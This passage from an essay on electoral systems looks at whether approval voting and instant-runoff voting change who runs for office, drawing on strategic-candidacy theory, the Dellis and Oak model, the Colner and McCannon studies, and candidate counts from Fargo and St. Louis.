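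The evidence from Brazil and France could also overstate how much a higher place helps a candidate under approval voting or IRV. Voters in a plurality election have only one vote each, so they can use second place to decide whom to unite behind. Under approval voting they can support the second and third candidates together, and under IRV their ballots can transfer, so they have less need for such a signal. If fewer people have to guess who is viable, the published order may have less influence than it does in Brazil or France.

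## Whether changing the ballot changes who runs

A potential candidate may stay out of an election for fear of splitting the vote, or because earlier results made another attempt look hopeless. A new ballot might remove either obstacle, but only the second depends on how people read published results.

With the 100 voters who rank L, M and R, candidate R has reason to fear splitting the vote. Suppose R, like R's supporters, prefers M to L. Under plurality voting and IRV, L wins if R runs, but M beats L by 60 to 40 if R stays out. Fuller results would give R more reason to stay out, because a table of head-to-head results would show R that M could beat L. According to Hamlin, Michael Bloomberg stayed out of the 2016 presidential race for this kind of reason.

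M could beat either rival but gets only 25 votes under plurality, and the official IRV table shows the same 25. If M and M's donors take that figure as all of M's support, M may be discouraged from running again. An approval total would show wider support if the other 75 voters like M, as they do with the warm scores.

Timing should help tell these effects apart. A rule that prevents vote splitting could attract new candidates to the first election that uses it, because they only need to understand the rule. A fuller record of support can't encourage candidates until an election has produced that record, so its effect should start with the second election.

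### Losing candidates who can change the winner

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, asked whether any rule could stop a losing candidate from affecting the result by standing or withdrawing. In their framework, a voting procedure takes the list of people standing and the voters' rankings of those people, and picks one of them as the winner. They consider two conditions:

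- Unanimity: if every voter ranks the same person first among those standing, that person wins.
- Candidate stability: when every potential candidate stands, the withdrawal of any one loser leaves the winner unchanged.

They proved that if there are at least three potential candidates and voters may rank them in any order, only a dictatorial procedure meets both conditions. Under such a procedure, one voter's favourite wins whenever all the potential candidates stand or all but one do.

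The 1998 draft of *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* has an example with three voters, who choose by majority between a and b, then between the winner and c. The first voter ranks the candidates a, b, c, the second b, c, a and the third c, a, b. If a won the first vote, c would win the second. The first voter likes c least, so they vote for b in the first vote, and b wins both. If c withdraws, a beats b by two votes to one. Candidate c loses either way, but if c prefers a to b, c can get a better result by withdrawing.

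The proof begins with elections in which every voter puts the same three candidates at the top. Dutta and colleagues show that, under the two conditions, the procedure must choose as if it followed one collective ranking of those three. Arrow's theorem then implies that one voter is a dictator in these elections, and applying candidate stability repeatedly shows that the same voter is a dictator in all the others.

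A candidate who could change the winner by withdrawing may not want to, but Dutta and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the weaker condition that no candidate would ever gain by withdrawing. They assume that candidates like themselves best and don't vote. The procedure therefore ignores candidates' preferences, so whenever a loser's withdrawal would change the winner, that loser might prefer the new winner. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) notes that some non-dictatorial procedures do meet both conditions when some voters are also candidates, as on a committee choosing its chair.

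According to *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (2013), every reasonable voting rule has some elections in which at least one potential candidate does better by staying out. In some cases, potential candidates' decisions about running never settle, because each new list of candidates gives somebody a reason to join or leave.

Like Arrow's theorem, these results show what can happen, not how often it does. If a rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, a loser's withdrawal can change who wins only when there is no Condorcet winner, as in the three-voter example, where majority preferences form a cycle. Graham-Squire and McCune found that American ranked elections almost always have a Condorcet winner, so under a Condorcet rule candidates there would seldom have this reason to stay out. Under IRV, R has this reason to stay out even though M is the Condorcet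 winner.

Rated ballots seem to escape the theorem, because its framework covers only procedures that use rankings. A loser's withdrawal doesn't change the other candidates' totals if voters judge each candidate without regard to who else is running, but it does if they judge candidates by comparison. With the cold scores, R's withdrawal made M the winner instead of L once voters rescaled their scores. The 2016 American survey suggests that people compare candidates more when they approve them than when they score them.

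### Clusters of similar candidates

A ballot that reduces vote splitting might attract allies of the existing candidates instead of people with new views. Economists study this with citizen-candidate models, in which any citizen can run for office at a cost and the winner carries out the policy they prefer, because nobody would believe a promise to do anything else. *Multiple Votes, Multiple Candidacies and Polarization* (Dellis and Oak, 2013) uses such a model to compare voting rules.

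In their example, a community elects someone to set a tax rate between 0 and 100 percent. A third of the voters want a rate below 40 percent, a third want one between 40 and 60 percent, and a third want one above 60 percent, with opinions spread evenly within each group. Of the six potential candidates, two want a rate of 50 percent, two want the same lower rate, and two want a rate equally far above 50. A person's loss from a tax rate is the square of its distance from the rate they want, with rates written as decimals. Running for office adds 0.02 to a candidate's loss.

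Suppose the low-tax candidates want a tax rate of 25 percent and the high-tax candidates want 75 percent. If one of each stands under plurality voting, they tie. If a moderate who wants 50 percent also stands, the 37.5 percent of voters who want rates between 37.5 and 62.5 percent would choose the moderate, and the other two candidates would get 31.25 percent each. The moderate would win and gain 0.0625, well above the 0.02 cost of standing. A two-way contest between 25 and 75 percent therefore can't last under plurality.

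The outcome changes if every voter must cast exactly two votes. Two low-tax and two high-tax candidates now run, and a moderate again considers entering the race.

| Candidate | Support if the moderate stands, one vote each | Support if the moderate stands, two votes each |
|---|---|---|
| Each low-tax candidate | 31.25% | 40.6% |
| The moderate | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Each high-tax candidate | 31.25% | 40.6% |

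Low-tax voters give both their votes to the low-tax pair, and high-tax voters give both of theirs to the high-tax pair. Centrists vote for the moderate but must also cast a second vote, which they give to a candidate from the nearer pair. Those second votes put all four rivals ahead of the moderate, who would lose and so doesn't run.

Neither candidate in a pair wants to withdraw. If one low-tax candidate did, low-tax voters would have to give their second vote to a high-tax candidate. Each high-tax candidate would then have support from 75 percent of voters, and the remaining low-tax candidate from 50 percent. The low-tax side's chance of winning would fall from one half to zero, so the candidate who withdrew would lose 0.125 and save 0.02.

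When voters have two votes each, a contest like this can last if the low-tax candidates favor a tax rate anywhere from 22 to 40 percent. Under plurality the range is 30 to 40 percent, because a second low-tax candidate would split the vote and the moderate can win more easily. Allowing a second vote therefore makes more extreme policies possible, although it would help the moderate if the list of three candidates were fixed.

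Approval voting can produce the same clusters. Suppose low-tax and high-tax voters approve only of their own side's pair, and centrists approve of the moderate and both members of the nearer pair. Each candidate in the two pairs then has 50 percent approval, and a moderate who enters has 37.5 percent. But low-tax and high-tax voters could just as honestly approve of the moderate too, and the moderate would then win with 100 percent. The result depends on whether those voters feel warmly or coldly towards the moderate, as it did with M.

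Dellis and Oak find no clusters under IRV, and less polarisation than under plurality. A second low-tax candidate gains nothing for their side, because when one of the pair is eliminated, the votes pass to the other. If the other candidates want tax rates of 25 and 75 percent, a moderate who stands gets the most first preferences and wins on transfers. But if they want 35 and 65 percent, the moderate gets only 25 percent of first preferences and is eliminated first.

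The clusters depend on voters using their extra votes, and many don't. In St. Louis in 2025, most supporters of the two front-runners marked nobody else, so a second similar candidate might well have split the vote. Dellis and Oak note that Roger Myerson and Robert Weber reached the opposite conclusion about approval voting and polarisation in 1993. Myerson and Weber's model has tactical voters and doesn't include candidates' decisions to stand.

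### Ranked ballots in 273 cities

*Running Towards Rankings* (Colner 2022) has the broadest evidence on what happens when American cities adopt IRV. Colner matched cities that had adopted it with others of similar size, income and population make-up, and registered the list before collecting any election results so that the results could not influence the choice of cities. The data cover more than 6,000 elections in 273 cities between 1995 and 2022.

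Colner used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in the number of candidates after a city switches to IRV and subtracts the change in comparable cities over the same period. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their trends were similar before the switch, which makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it. These are the estimates for the first election under IRV:

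| Candidates counted | Change in mayoral races | Change in council races |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who stood | +2.13 | +1.22 |
| Those with at least 5% of the vote | +0.54 | +0.73 |
| Those with at least 70% as many votes as the winner | +0.06 | −0.05 |

In races that fill several seats, the 70 percent measure uses the winner with the fewest votes. About three quarters of the extra mayoral candidates and two fifths of the extra council candidates got less than 5 percent of the vote. The number of serious contenders didn't change measurably. The estimated mayoral increase on the 5 percent measure is less certain than the other estimated increases.

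Colner's summary for New America, *The Short-Term Impact of Ranked-Choice Voting on Candidate Entry and Descriptive Representation*, puts the increases at about 2.5 candidates for mayoral races and 0.75 for council races, so the sizes depend somewhat on the analysis. The study later appeared in the *American Journal of Political Science* with the same broad conclusions, according to UC Davis' *Recent PhD Dr. Jonathan Colner publishes on ranked choice voting*.

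Vote totals are an awkward measure of viability here because the dispute is about whether they understate support. L leads the 100 voters with 40 first preferences, so a candidate needs 28, or 70 percent of L's total, to count as viable. R qualifies with 35, but M doesn't with 25, although M would beat either of the others one-on-one. If IRV attracted broadly acceptable candidates like M, a measure based on first preferences could miss them. Colner's one check that doesn't use votes covers the four cities in California, where candidates can describe their occupation on the ballot. The number of candidates with government experience didn't rise there after the switch.

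The increase also faded. In council races, only the first IRV election had significantly more candidates. In mayoral races, the first two did, but the estimated increase then shrank and was negative by the fifth election. Many cities had adopted IRV recently and held only one or two elections with it, so the later estimates come from fewer places and are less precise. They still show no sign of the growth one would expect if each set of results encouraged more people to run.

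Colner's preferred explanation is novelty. A new voting system attracts press coverage, and inexperienced people overestimate how much it will help them. Small surveys of candidates in Minneapolis fit this account. In 2009, the first year of IRV there, 19 percent said it had hurt their campaign, and in 2017, 44 percent said so.

The early timing would also fit IRV easing the fear of splitting the vote. If Black or Latino community leaders had been limiting their community to one candidate, IRV should have let others run. Colner therefore examined cities where exactly one Black candidate, or exactly one Latino candidate, had run in the last election before the switch. Neither group of cities had a lasting increase. This is a rough test, since there may have been one candidate because only one person wanted the job.

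Many cities have too few candidates for vote splitting to matter. In Colner's data, 25 percent of mayoral elections and 30 percent of council elections were uncontested. Even when many candidates run, organisations may still prefer to back just one. Nearly every major union in New York endorsed only one of the 13 candidates in the 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, the first to use IRV.

Hamlin's argument suggests that the effect may also have faded because newcomers ran once, saw how few first-round votes they got and didn't run again. Colner collected candidates' names and vote totals but doesn't report whether those with low totals were less likely to return, so the study can't distinguish this explanation from novelty.

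Maine's congressional elections raise the same difficulty. New America's *Claim 6*, a review of research on who runs under IRV, reports that independents ran in both of the state's districts in 2018, when Maine first used IRV for congressional elections. They won 8.7 percent of first preferences in one district, and 5.7 and 2.4 percent in the other. In 2020 no independent or minor-party candidate ran in either. The 2018 results may have discouraged them, but New America also points to the pandemic, a polarising presidential election and the difficulty of unseating an incumbent without a national party's help.

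### A larger estimate from three large cities

McCannon (2022), in *Ranked Choice Voting in Mayoral Elections*, found a much bigger increase, about 9.5 more mayoral candidates per election, after Minneapolis, Oakland and St. Paul adopted IRV. McCannon used the synthetic control method, which compares each city with a weighted mix of other cities. The mix for Minneapolis, for example, is 92 percent Madison, Wisconsin. The mix should resemble the city before the change, so a gap that opens afterwards estimates the effect.

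Much of the disagreement between McCannon and Colner comes from which candidates each study counted. McCannon counted those in the general election, while Colner also counted those in the primary. Before IRV, a primary cut the Minneapolis field to two for the general election. IRV removed the primary, and the next three general elections averaged 23.3 candidates. Some of the added candidates would previously have run in the primary and lost.

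McCannon's three cities gained about 9.4 candidates each on average, or 28 in total, but Minneapolis accounts for about 21 of them. Oakland and St. Paul averaged about 3.5, not far above Colner's 2.1. McCannon also ran the calculation on cities that hadn't changed their voting rule. Nearly half of them diverged from their comparisons by more than St. Paul did, so St. Paul's increase could easily be chance. The evidence for Oakland is stronger, though still borderline.

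The gap in the number of candidates between Oakland and its comparison was 3.75 times as large after the ballot change as before it. McCannon misreads this as Oakland having 3.75 times as many candidates as its comparison. McCannon's headline estimate also averages three elections together, so it can't show whether the increase faded.

### Candidate numbers in Fargo and St. Louis

Approval voting has a much shorter record in public elections. In 2017, before Fargo adopted it, a presentation on the City of Fargo website said that it "helps to lower barriers to entry" and gave the number of candidates in the city's earlier races. The table adds later elections to those counts and leaves out an off-year vote in 2015. Each commission election fills two seats.

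| Year | Voting rule | Commission candidates | Mayoral candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Plurality | 6 | 2 |
| 2004 | Plurality | 7 | no election |
| 2006 | Plurality | 4 | 6 |
| 2008 | Plurality | 4 | no election |
| 2010 | Plurality | 4 | 4 |
| 2012 | Plurality | 4 | no election |
| 2014 | Plurality | 7 | 2 |
| 2016 | Plurality | 11 | no election |
| 2018 | Plurality | 9 | 1 |
| 2020 | Approval | 7 | no election |
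| 2022 | Approval | 15 | 7 |
| 2024 | Approval | 7 | no election |
| 2026 | Plurality | 8 | 5 |

An average of 9.7 people ran for the commission under approval voting, compared with 6.2 in the earlier plurality elections, but the average for 2016 and 2018, just before the change, was already 10. The counts for those two years come from the city's presentation and from KVRR's *Tony Gehrig Eager to Continue Helping Fargo in Second Term*, a local news report in which Gehrig called the 2018 field one of the most competitive in recent memory. The approval average also depends heavily on 2022. WDAY Radio's *Mahoney, Piepkorn win reelection in City of Fargo races* reports that 15 people ran for the two seats that year, while the elections before and after had seven candidates each.

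The mayoral races offer slightly better evidence for approval voting. The incumbent ran unopposed in 2018, but in 2022 he was one of seven candidates, the largest field in the city's history according to KVRR's *Mahoney reelected mayor with more than double the votes of runner-up*. However, that was the only mayoral election Fargo held under approval voting.

After the state ban, five people ran for mayor in 2026 under plurality. MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026) describes two of them as broadly conservative, two as liberal and one as moderate. The political scientist Andrew Eggers told MPR News that plurality had "already failed", because it works better when parties reduce the field beforehand. In that race, the risk of splitting the vote didn't keep similar candidates from running against each other, although an open seat may have made the risk seem worth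 taking.

A poor result does not always discourage a candidate from running again. Arlette Preston finished fourth in Fargo's 2018 commission race under the old ballot, according to City of Fargo's *July 2 2018 minutes* (2018). She ran again in 2020, in the city's first approval election, and won a seat.

In St. Louis, the number of mayoral candidates fell after the city adopted approval voting. Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri (2017)* lists seven Democrats, three Republicans and several minor-party and independent candidates for the last open seat before the change. Four people ran in 2021, when the seat was open again, and four ran in 2025. Three of the 2021 candidates, Tishaura Jones, Lewis Reed and Andrew Jones, had also run in 2017, and only Cara Spencer was new. The Center for Election Science nevertheless describes the 2021 race as an opening for "fresh voices".

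Approval voting may not have caused the fall in the number of candidates. When St. Louis adopted it, the city also replaced its party primaries with a single nonpartisan primary (Ballotpedia, *St. Louis to use new mayoral primary system for first time*, 2021). Under the old system, a Republican or a Libertarian could reach the general election by winning a small primary. Now all candidates compete for the same two places in the general election, which gives minor-party candidates less reason to file.

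These figures are weak evidence of whether approval voting changes the number of candidates. Fargo held three elections under approval voting, and St. Louis has held two for mayor. A retiring incumbent or a local controversy can add or remove several candidates, and neither city has a matched group of comparison cities like Colner's. The results are compatible with a modest increase, a modest decrease or no change, but they are evidence against the claim that approval voting reliably produces larger fields.

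### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have compared the same kinds of offices under ranked and rated ballots over several elections while tracking what losing candidates did next. Researchers would record each loser's published total and place, then check whether that person, or someone with similar backing, ran again. Ideally, they would also survey how much voters liked each candidate, so they could compare candidates with equal support but different published totals. If low totals keep people from running, the candidates with lower totals should run again less often.

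Few existing elections can be used to test this. Approval voting has ended in Fargo, leaving only St. Louis. Dartmouth's student elections have used both IRV and approval voting, but few students are enrolled long enough for a discouraging result to keep them out of the next race. A partial test is possible now for ranked ballots, because Colner's records could show whether a candidate who gets 3 percent under IRV is more or less likely to run again than one who gets 3 percent under plurality. The French and Brazilian studies of close finishes, by Granzier and colleagues and by Anagol and Fujiwara, linked one election to the next in this way. But they compared candidates under a single voting rule, so they couldn't test whether a different ballot would have changed who ran again.
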